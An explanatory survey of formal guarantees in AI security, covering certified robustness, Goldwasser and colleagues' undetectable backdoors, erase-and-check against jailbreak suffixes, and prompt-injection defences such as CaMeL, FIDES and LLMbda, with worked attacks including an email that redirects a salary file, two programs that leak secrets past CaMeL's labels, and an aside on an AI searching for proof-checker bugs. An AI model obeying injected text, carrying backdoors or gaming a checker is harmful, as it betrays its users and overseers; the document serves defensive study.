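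*LipNeXt* (2026) argues against smoothing for critical uses because even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high and each picture needs thousands of runs. It instead uses a network whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. The gap between the scores of the top class and the runner-up then shows, without sampling, how far the input can safely change before the classification might change. LipNeXt extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters.

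*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual competition for network verification tools, shows that what certified classifiers can do is limited. It includes figures for networks that a contributor trained with current methods to make them easy to certify. In these figures, the attacker may change every colour value at once, each by up to the stated number of steps.

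| Picture collection | Allowed change, in steps of 255 | Right on unaltered pictures | Right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

The network in the second row gets 43% of pictures wrong even without an attack, so few people would deploy it just for its certificates.

### Exact verification

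The certified figures in the table come from a verifier that needs no random noise. Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that no allowed change alters the answer or finds one that does.

The usual tools calculate the range of values each neuron can output, layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2x − y, where x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 1 and 4. The proof is complete if the right class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest. But the ranges are often too wide. If a value between 0 and 1 reaches a later neuron twice with opposite signs, the two contributions cancel, but simple range arithmetic gives anything from −1 to 1. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a neuron is on or off, and calculates tighter ranges for each. Each split can double the number of cases, so the work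 can grow exponentially.

This works very well on small networks. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about them with a limit of under two minutes per question, though some had originally taken days. The required property held in 139 cases, and the tools found inputs that violated it in the other 47.

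Results are weaker on larger networks. On image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the winning tool settled 80% of 200 questions. The proposers had already excluded the easiest ones. One benchmark uses two vision transformers, image classifiers that share their basic design with language models. The proposers shrank them to at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible. A language model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 13,000 times as large. Two other benchmarks include bigger transformers, but only four or five input values can vary. The biggest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but in some of the questions about it the attacker can change only one pixel.

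Verifiers can have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Rounding can cause subtler errors. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but the computer running the network rounds them, so an answer very close to the boundary can change. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof of such claims.

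### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Verification is even harder when the attacker trained the network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests, but the firm has planted a backdoor. The firm sells customers a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

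One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier looks for a valid signature hidden in the application and changes its decision if it finds one. A bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions would have to forge a signature to discover this. The proof assumes, as ordinary online security does, that forgery is computationally infeasible. The proof doesn't cover a bank that can read the classifier's code.

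A stronger kind of backdoor stays hidden even if the bank inspects every weight and all the training data. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. One proof assumes that certain problems involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other assumes the same about a hidden cluster in a random graph. The proofs don't show that anyone can do this to a modern language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned training data usually leave detectable traces.

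The result implies that where such a backdoor exists, no correct and efficient verifier can certify even an honestly trained and perfectly robust classifier. In the backdoored classifier, every input has a close neighbour that gets a different answer, so a correct verifier can't certify any input at that distance. If an efficient verifier could certify inputs of the honest classifier, it could be used to distinguish the two classifiers, which the theorem rules out. Exact verifiers avoid the contradiction because they may need exponential time.

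Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by having the bank run the classifier on many noisy copies of each input and take a majority vote. The certificate applies to the vote, and it holds whether or not the underlying network has a backdoor. This only works if the bank knows how large the firm's alterations to an input can be. A firm that knows how much noise to expect can design a larger alteration, and adding enough noise to defeat it may make the classifier useless.

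Goldwasser and colleagues also examine other remedies. A little extra training doesn't remove the signature backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the firm followed the training procedure, but producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach also doesn't suit a bank that is paying for expertise and has no procedure of its own to prescribe. In 2025, Goldwasser published a paper on removing backdoors without detecting them.

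### Erase-and-check for language models

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, measure an attack by the number of tokens it adds. Their threat model comes from jailbreaks that attach a string of apparent nonsense to a forbidden request. One such 20-token string cut the share of harmful prompts that GPT-3.5 handled safely to 16%.

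The defence, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on versions of it with some tokens deleted, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose the filter flags a forbidden request, and an attacker adds at most d tokens to it. If the defence tries every deletion of up to d tokens, one version will be the original request, so the prompt will be blocked. This holds whatever text the attacker adds within that limit, including strings no one has invented yet.

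The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If they can only go at the end, protection against 20 tokens takes 20 extra checks. If they can go anywhere, a prompt of 100 tokens with up to 3 deletions needs

100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,750

extra checks. With up to 6 deletions the figure is about 1.27 billion. On Kumar and colleagues' own test prompts, with a small, fast filter, the average time rose from 0.32 seconds for two deletions to 28 seconds for six. The attacker, meanwhile, only has to type a few more words.

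The certificate is also only as good as the filter, a caveat that Majumdar and Chavan repeat. A filter built on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts, so the certified figure is 92%. A smaller model trained for the job caught all 120 of its test prompts. That is a strong result, but a filter that misses one prompt in forty would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 120. Attackers also don't pick requests at random. If they find a wording that the filter misses, they need no added tokens, and the certificate doesn't apply to that wording.

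Kumar and colleagues also offer a faster version that checks a random 30% of the deletions. It caught over 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but it has no certificate. The test attack targeted only the filter, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an adaptive attack.

### What a distance leaves out

Mathematicians can define the set of all inputs within distance R of a picture, but they have no agreed definition of "every harmful request, however phrased," and a proof can't cover an undefined set. Measuring the distance between requests by counting changed words doesn't help much. "Take this medicine with alcohol" and "Never take this medicine with alcohol" differ by one word and mean opposite things, while two requests for the same poison may have no words in common.

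One benchmark in the 2026 competition tries to cover rewordings that keep a sentence's meaning. It starts with sentences such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, and adds generated rewordings of each. A language model turns each version into a list of 30 numbers. Verifiers must then prove that a small network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all the versions of a sentence. A proof covers the whole box, but the box may miss new rewordings and include sentences with a different meaning.

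Physical changes are easier to describe, although the ranges can be tiny. Another benchmark certifies an indoor robot's vision against camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre and a four-thousandth of a degree. Verified software has a milder form of the same difficulty, since a program can meet its written specification without doing what its owner intended.

Certificates are most useful where something outside the model limits the attacker. Malware detection is one candidate, because an attacker who alters a malicious program must keep it working. The competition includes malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters. A limit on the number of altered bytes is realistic if the attacker can patch only a small part of the file, but not if they can rewrite the whole program.

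Certificates for network intrusion detection can also fail to match what an attacker can do. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that its detector resisted a fixed set of attacks at least as often as its certificates guaranteed, and up to 30 percentage points more often. But those attacks could shift every affected measurement by a set amount, while the certificates limited the combined (Euclidean) distance of all the shifts. If an attacker can shift 25 measurements by 0.05 each, the combined distance is 0.25, so a certificate with a radius of 0.05 doesn't cover most of the attacker's options.

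Sensors are probably the best case. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much life is left in an aircraft part from 400 to 800 sensor readings. Some of the questions were whether the estimate stays within bounds when between 2 and 16 readings are wrong by 5% to 40%. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about these networks, finding that the property held in 45 and failed in 17. An engineer can use such a proof directly if an attacker can reach only a few sensors and the hardware rejects readings outside a fixed range. The wiring and software around the network have to enforce both limits.

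## Proofs about the software around the model

Engineers can also prove properties of the software around the model rather than the model itself. They assume that an attacker may control every word the model writes, then prove limits on what the rest of the system will do with those words. This is the strongest case for guarantees in AI security, because the rest of the system is ordinary software with exact rules, which computer scientists have long known how to reason about. The proof also still holds if attackers find a new way to fool the model.

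### Why a prompt can't be repaired like a database query

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published the practical argument for this approach, in which David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases through SQL, the language programs use to query them. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, a visitor who types SQL can read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sets the command in advance and leaves a blank for the visitor's text, which the database never treats as a command.

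This works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model continues whatever text it is given, which is why the hidden line in the candidate's CV could work. Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to prioritize its owner's instructions, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

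He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Designers should assume that anyone who gets text in front of the model can use every tool the model has, and should ask how bad that would be. Fixed limits on actions then matter more than detecting malicious text, which attackers can reword endlessly. He takes one simple rule from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would keep only the tools its owner would give that stranger.

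### One malicious email

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models, one with tools and one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds labelled data and a policy check to this design.

Suppose a user asks her assistant to send a client the document he requested in his last email. An attacker has sent an email that appears to come from the client and contains a hidden instruction to send the company's salary file to the attacker's address.

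1. The planner, a model that can call tools, sees only the user's request. It writes a short program to fetch the email, find the document's name and the client's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as coming from outside.
3. A quarantined reader, the second model, extracts the name and the address. It may obey the hidden instruction, but it has no tools, so all it can do is return the wrong answers. Here it returns the name of the salary file and the attacker's address.
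4. The interpreter labels both answers as derived from the email. It then fetches the salary file, whose label lists the people allowed to receive it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. The attacker isn't on the list, so the interpreter blocks the message or, as TechSpot describes, asks the user to confirm it.

The split between planner and reader keeps the attacker from adding steps to the program, but it doesn't protect the values the program passes around, so the policy check is necessary. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of a user who asks the agent to pay an invoice. An attacker can redirect the payment without any hidden instruction by putting their own account number on the invoice. Girrens and Wang also point out that CaMeL's protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

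### Labels on the conversation

FIDES, the design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, suits an agent that plans as it goes. It labels every piece of data for secrecy and trustworthiness, and the conversation takes on the labels of everything in it. Once an untrusted email enters the conversation, the agent can no longer use tools that require trusted input.

A single email could therefore make the agent nearly useless. To avoid this, FIDES stores the result of a tool call in a variable that the planner can pass on without seeing the contents, but only when the result would add a restriction to the conversation. The planner can also ask a question about hidden text if the answer has a fixed form, such as yes or no. An answer chosen from eight categories gives an attacker at most three bits of influence, though a single bit is enough to turn "reject" into "approve".

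The design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The plan-first calendar agent is one example. Another is the map-reduce pattern, which Willison illustrates with a search through files. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is relevant, and the system then gathers the relevant files. Text in a hostile file can cause that file to be included, but it can't change the result for any other file.

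A pattern is only a plan for a secure system, and the program that implements it may still have mistakes. FIDES comes with a noninterference theorem for one particular agent loop, which means that what an observer sees doesn't depend on the secrets being protected. CaMeL is more flexible because its planner can write many different programs, but the CaMeL paper offers no comparable theorem and calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

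### Two leaks in CaMeL

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two ways for a program to leak secrets past CaMeL's labels. Suppose the agent manages a bank account and mustn't reveal whether the balance is high. CaMeL correctly blocks a program that sends an email only when the balance is high, because the decision to send depends on a secret. The leaking program uses two extra variables, A and B, which both start as true and public:

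1. If the balance is high, set A to false.
2. If A is true, set B to false.
3. If B is true, send the email.

When the balance is high, step 1 changes A, and CaMeL labels A as secret. Step 2 then leaves B unchanged, so B keeps its public label although its value now depends on the balance. The email passes the check, and its arrival reveals that the balance is high. When the balance is low, step 2 makes B false and no email goes out. CaMeL relabels a variable only when the program changes it, but here B reveals the balance by staying unchanged. The trick dates back to a 1974 computer science paper.

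The other leak is in CaMeL's retry loop, which is ordinary Python code that doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most systems of this kind tolerate one leaked bit per run, but the loop lets a program adapt its test after each attempt. Twenty yes-or-no results are enough to identify one balance among about a million.

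Neither leak is easy for a stranger to exploit, because the planner writes the program before anyone reads the stranger's email. The danger is greater if the planner is hostile or accidentally writes a program with such a leak. A system that comes with a guarantee should still rule out both leaks, since its users can't inspect every program the planner writes.

### A theorem about every program

Garby and colleagues' remedy is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and every operation passes the labels on. LLMbda stops a program that is about to change something public because of a secret. Retry loops are written in the language, so the labels follow the data from one attempt to the next.

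Noninterference compares two runs of a program whose inputs differ only in what the observer isn't allowed to see. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of what the observer sees. It makes one exception, because a secret may affect whether a program finishes at all. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

Δ ≤ (p₁ + p₂) / 2

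where Δ is the statistical distance between the two sets of visible results, a standard measure of how much probabilities differ. If both runs always finish, Δ is zero and the observer learns nothing. If each run fails to finish 2% of the time, no visible result can be more than two percentage points likelier in one run than in the other.

To prove this, Garby and colleagues define an imaginary version of each program that replaces a computation with a dummy value as soon as the computation's label becomes too secret for the observer. This version can't depend on the secret, so it behaves identically in both runs. It also produces every visible result at least as often as the real program. The real runs can therefore differ only in how often they fail to finish.

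Lean, the proof-checking language that Majumdar and Chavan also used, checked the whole argument. The theorem covers every program in LLMbda, including those a model writes while the agent runs, and it doesn't assume that the model behaves well. It also applies to the actual software that calls the model, because Garby and colleagues proved that this software matches the mathematical description. Their proof assumes that the model's responses follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation.

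The theorem still relies on people to label each source of data correctly and to put a check in front of each sensitive tool. It also treats those sources as part of the program, which simplifies how real agents exchange data with outside services. The largest exception is that LLMbda deliberately lets a program "endorse" untrusted data, relabelling it as trusted, because many tasks are impossible otherwise. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets. But once a program has endorsed an attacker's text, the labels no longer stop that text from determining what the agent does.

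### Two successes in 1,296 attacked runs

AgentDojo, the usual test for these designs, has 97 simulated tasks in areas such as banking, office work and travel. The attacks are instructions hidden in data that the agent reads. Garby and colleagues tested their agent, Randori, on the 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each. They ran every combination three times with each of three models, and Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs.

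Most of the protection comes from the plan-first design. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool or file that the user's task would never call for, so it generally fails whether or not the system tracks labels. Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, and only five of the 622 completed attacks succeeded. The test therefore provides fairly little evidence about how much the labels add. The sample is also small, so even a perfect score on the 47 harder combinations would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of more than 7%.

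The plan-first design can fail too. Two of the five attacks that succeeded against CaMeL when it ran without its checks were among the 97 easier combinations. In both, the agent's task was to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner had written a program that would run whichever tool the file named, so the attacker could choose the tools.

Both attacks that beat Randori targeted the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's planner had endorsed the file. Without that endorsement, the attack would have failed, but the agent couldn't have paid an honest bill either. An honest bill and a fraudulent one have identical labels because they come from the same file and go to the same tool. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original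 evaluation was also of this kind, and CaMeL's threat model excluded it.

No attack succeeded with CaMeL's checks on, but the system also completed far fewer tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no attacker, it finished 32 of 48 runs correctly with the checks off and 18 with them on. Randori finished 36. The comparison favours Randori somewhat, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data. The runs covered only 16 different tasks, so each completion rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more.

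### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

Noninterference is too strict for some useful agents. A calendar assistant that tells people when its owner is free has to reveal private data. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as relatively secure if an attacker can't use it to tell apart any two secrets that the reference agent would not let them tell apart.

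In Dongol's main example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. An instruction injected into the email tells the agent to open a web address containing the account number, which sends the number to the attacker who runs the website. The reference agent never opens a web page during this task, so the leak is entirely due to the injection.

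The remedy is a fence, a rule that takes away the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still try to open the address, but the software blocks the call. By Dongol's more general fence theorem, every possible plan is relatively secure if the software withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives those tools back. Each injected call then fails silently, so the attacker sees exactly what the reference agent would have shown.

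If the fence goes up after the agent has read the email but before it looks up the account number, the model can still send out private data left over from an earlier session. Security also depends on the combination of tools. In this example, an agent that can only read the inbox is secure, and so is one that can only open web pages, but an agent that can do both leaks data, so a company can't establish that an agent is safe by approving its tools one at a time.

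Some agents have to send a message after reading untrusted text, so a fence would stop them from working. They can ask for approval instead, but Dongol shows that the protection depends on what the user approves. Suppose Alice approves a reply to an email, and the software takes this as permission to use the email tool once. An injected instruction can make the agent use that permission to send her private data instead of her reply. If she approves the exact message, the software will send only that message.

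Exact approval still leaks a little information to an attacker who can measure when messages leave. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call is allowed and the message leaves one step early, so the attacker learns that the two match. The proof covers what the software does with an approval, but not whether people read what they approve.

Dongol acknowledges that the basic definition also has a weakness. Suppose an agent is meant to say whether a caller's guess at a four-digit PIN is right, but an injection makes it reveal the PIN. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two PINs, some guess would distinguish them. But a correct answer to one wrong guess eliminates only one of 10,000 possibilities, while the injection reveals the whole PIN. Dongol defines a stricter version that excludes this agent, and agents protected by a fence satisfy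 that version too.

The fence theorem applies only if each injection makes at most one tool call and the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover real models whose actions depend on a secret or an error message they have read. It also doesn't cover differences in the number of messages an attacker receives, although the attacker could easily count them.

Dongol's framework excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, which rules out many general-purpose assistants. It also excludes side channels, and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as an attacker's search engine. It covers only leaks, so an agent can still count as secure if an injection makes it delete files or pay the wrong person without revealing anything. An agent whose software refuses every call is also relatively secure, so somebody has to check separately that the agent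 does any work.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most test results for these designs come from attacks written before the defence existed. Such results are a poor guide to security, since adaptive attacks later broke many defences that train or filter the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks every tool call against written rules. A language model writes and updates those rules, so they tried to persuade that model to permit the malicious call.

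On three parts of AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. One of the three parts had no successful attacks even without a defence. Excluding that part raises the three averages to 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%, but the pattern is the same.

The result is encouraging but weak. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds this type of defence. They used a small model (seven billion parameters) and a single handwritten attack. That attack may have done worse than the standard one because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, which is the obvious way around a rule that can't be broken.

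PACE (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call just before it runs and reduces ordinary performance by at most three percentage points. A small adaptive search failed on all 30 of its targets, which is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. However, the full proof doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, including those that measured the performance loss. The tested version can restore a call that one of its two checks has blocked, and can alter a call without checking the result again.

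### The price in lost tasks

Systems with stricter enforcement have completed considerably less useful work. In the table, the Progent figures come from runs under attack, and the others come from runs without an attacker, except for those on TypeGuard, another information-flow system, where it is unclear from the report whether there was an attacker. SPA is Girrens and Wang's own system, which they also tested on a version of AgentDojo with several connected requests.

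| System | Test | Tasks completed without the checks | Tasks completed with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard | Workplace chat | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| SPA | AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA | Connected requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| Progent | Three parts of AgentDojo | 45.2% | 27.1% |

In every row, the checks prevent the agent from completing 40% to 47% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The losses are similar even though different groups built the systems and tested them with different models. CaMeL's designers reported a much smaller loss, from 84% of tasks for an undefended agent to 77%, but they used another model and more of the benchmark. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in Narisetty and colleagues' test, and CaMeL used nearly three times as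 many tokens as an undefended agent.

Girrens and Wang attribute most of their loss to plans that pass a tool's untrusted output to a more sensitive tool. Paying an invoice, replying to an address found in an email and adding a meeting from an invitation all require this. Better programming could recover some of the lost tasks, but recovering all of them would also allow some attacks, as the fraudulent payment file showed. The usual compromise is to ask the user about each doubtful action, which makes the guarantee depend on the user's judgement.

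### What the proofs guarantee

Under their assumptions, the proofs guarantee that an attacker's text can't make the agent take an action the rules forbid, and that labelled secrets can't reach people the labels exclude, however cleverly the text is worded. This is very valuable to a company that mainly fears stolen files or unauthorised payments.

But the guarantee depends on correct labels. LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, and Narisetty and colleagues describe a similar default in FIDES, so a forgotten label removes the protection without warning. Agents with memory also need to keep labels on the data they save. In Girrens and Wang's invoice example, the agent saves the attacker's account number on Monday and pays the invoice on Tuesday, so SPA stores the original label with the data.

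Even perfect labels don't guarantee that what the agent writes is true. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a supplier's contract, and hidden text in the contract makes the model leave out a penalty clause. The agent has read one file and shown the user a summary, as she asked. It has leaked nothing and broken no rule, but she may sign the contract because of the summary. The CaMeL paper says explicitly that the system doesn't try to prevent this. The software could warn her that the summary comes from untrusted text, but it would have to give the same warning about an accurate summary.

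## What formally verified systems have delivered

The agent designs in the previous section are new, and few have faced determined attackers. Other software has had machine-checked proofs for well over a decade, and professionals have attacked some of it with full access to the code. Its record shows how much protection a proof gives in practice.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small version of the program at the centre of an operating system. The kernel controls the whole machine, so an attacker who takes it over gets everything else as well. seL4 does little more than share out memory and processor time, pass messages between programs and enforce each program's permissions. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language that controls the processor directly.

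In 2009, a team in Australia proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel is functionally correct. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do, then used a more detailed intermediate version to prove that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. The proof covers every input and rules out whole classes of bugs without listing each one. For example, no operation in the specification writes past the end of a block of memory, so code that conforms to it can't contain a buffer overflow.

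Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, counts 7,500 verified lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof, or nearly 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, much of it spent on new tools. The kernel proof itself took about twelve. Even at a rate of twelve person-years per 7,500 lines, a million-line program would need 1,600 person-years.

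The 2009 proof left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumed that the compiler was correct and that the hardware "works as advertised", as seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* puts it. The team later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so users needn't trust the compiler where this extension applies. Another extension shows that the kernel doesn't leak information between programs. The seL4 project still lists boot code, assembly, hardware and direct memory access among its assumptions. Direct memory access lets devices such as network cards write to memory by themselves, so a hostile card could overwrite the kernel even if the kernel's code has no faults.

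### Attacks on verified aircraft

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 and other verified software in its HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme from 2012 to 2017. The developers tried their software first on a small quadcopter, then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a much larger helicopter. Professional penetration testers attacked the software with access to the design documents, the source code and the results of the developers' own analysis.

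The testers broke into an ordinary quadcopter through an unpatched flaw in its video camera. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they overwrote the encryption keys that protected the aircraft's link to its ground station and flew it back to their own base. They couldn't take over the version with verified software. A correct kernel can prevent an attacker who controls the camera's program from reading or changing any other program's memory, so the camera flaw no longer gives access to the flight controls.

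In August 2021, DARPA brought the drone to DEF CON, a hacker convention, and invited attendees to attack it. They failed, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers. Heiser is not a neutral source, but the result agrees with the earlier tests.

This is strong evidence that a proof can stop skilled attackers who know exactly how a system works. But DARPA (2025) says the exercises also identified weaknesses that the developers could then address, so they don't show that the whole aircraft was free of faults. The protection was also expensive. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* puts the project that brought seL4 to these aircraft at US$18 million over four and a half years.

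### Parts that nobody verified

Researchers have found serious faults in other verified systems. Most of the faults were in code the proof didn't cover, in a false assumption, or in the specification.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program specifies. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from a British research agency, reports that it took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Over three years, the testers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in these compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

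The testers also found faults in CompCert, but these were in parts without a proof. Its middle section, which the proof covered, had none of the bugs they found in that section of every other compiler. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors, after testing it for about six years of processor time. The seL4 project quotes this result when explaining why it still tests a verified kernel.

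*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified systems that run across several computers and must keep their data consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, in supporting tools and in the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and network. The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

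They contrasted this with the many known protocol bugs in unverified systems. On a mailing list about system safety, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with what other techniques would achieve for the same money. This is a good objection because several person-years of testing would also have removed many bugs, though testing couldn't have shown that none remained.

Customers may not know which parts of a system are verified. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries reputed to be formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the Signal messaging app. Cryspen, which develops one of the libraries, says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of its code is verified yet. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) later put the count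 at 16 vulnerabilities across six projects. Some of them involved false proofs and unsound axioms, so the verified parts weren't always safe either.

### Assumptions that were false

Differential privacy adds enough random noise to published statistics that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. The usual proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, and Ilya Mironov used this rounding to break the protection. In a presentation on verified software, Lean (2026) describes a remedy called SampCert, which proves that the code generating the noise is correct as it actually runs. Amazon uses SampCert in a commercial service, and for one common type of noise it is more than twice as fast as a standard unverified library. Users still have to trust the tool that turns the verified program into the deployed one.

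A proof's assumptions can also fail in the software that the verified program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test that ran many generated inputs through a verified version of the compression library zlib. The test found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the unverified C++ code that Lean programs need in order to run. A second bug let an attacker make the program stop working, which the specification did not rule out.

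A formal guarantee also depends on the proof checker being correct. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed the proof checker Lean accepting a bogus short proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean also checked the LLMbda theorem from the previous section. The bug is little reason to doubt that result, because a proof written in good faith is unlikely to depend on such a bug by accident, and anyone can recheck the proof on a repaired version. An AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find such a bug.

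### The proof that missed the Wi-Fi attack

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. The phone then encrypts each packet with the key and a counter, and it must never use the same counter value twice with the same key. Researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and lets each device confirm the other's identity.

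In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack on the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2. The attacker makes the router's third handshake message arrive again, so the phone reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter. Later packets then repeat earlier counter values, which can be enough to decrypt them. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* calls the result a total loss of the privacy the protocol is meant to provide.

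Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) points out that the WPA2 handshake had a formal security proof before the KRACK attack was discovered. The theorem remains true during the attack because the attacker never learns the key or impersonates anyone. The attack makes a device, such as a phone, install the same key twice, and nobody had specified that this must not happen.

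*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, presented the first model detailed enough to reveal the KRACK attack. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and the analysis took about a year of one person's work. The paper proved that the patched protocol resists KRACK and a much larger class of attacks. The proof is an improvement, but it came three years after KRACK was disclosed, when researchers already knew what to look for.

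### Proposals to extend proof to AI

The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For seL4, the world model only describes how a processor runs instructions. For an AI system, it would have to describe the chemistry if the system runs a chemical plant, or the people if the system advises them.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provable safety is the only way to guarantee control over very powerful AI, and that AI itself could soon do much of the proving. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a demonstration in which a neural network learned to add numbers. Another program converted what the network had learned into Python code, and his team proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. This avoids the difficulty of verifying a large network directly,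 but only if the extracted code replaces the network. Tegmark calls it a toy example. Addition also has an exact definition, unlike most tasks people give language models.

Tegmark wants the law to forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it already forbids selling drugs without them. But drug companies get their numbers from trials on a sample of people, and such trials are much closer to tests than to proofs.

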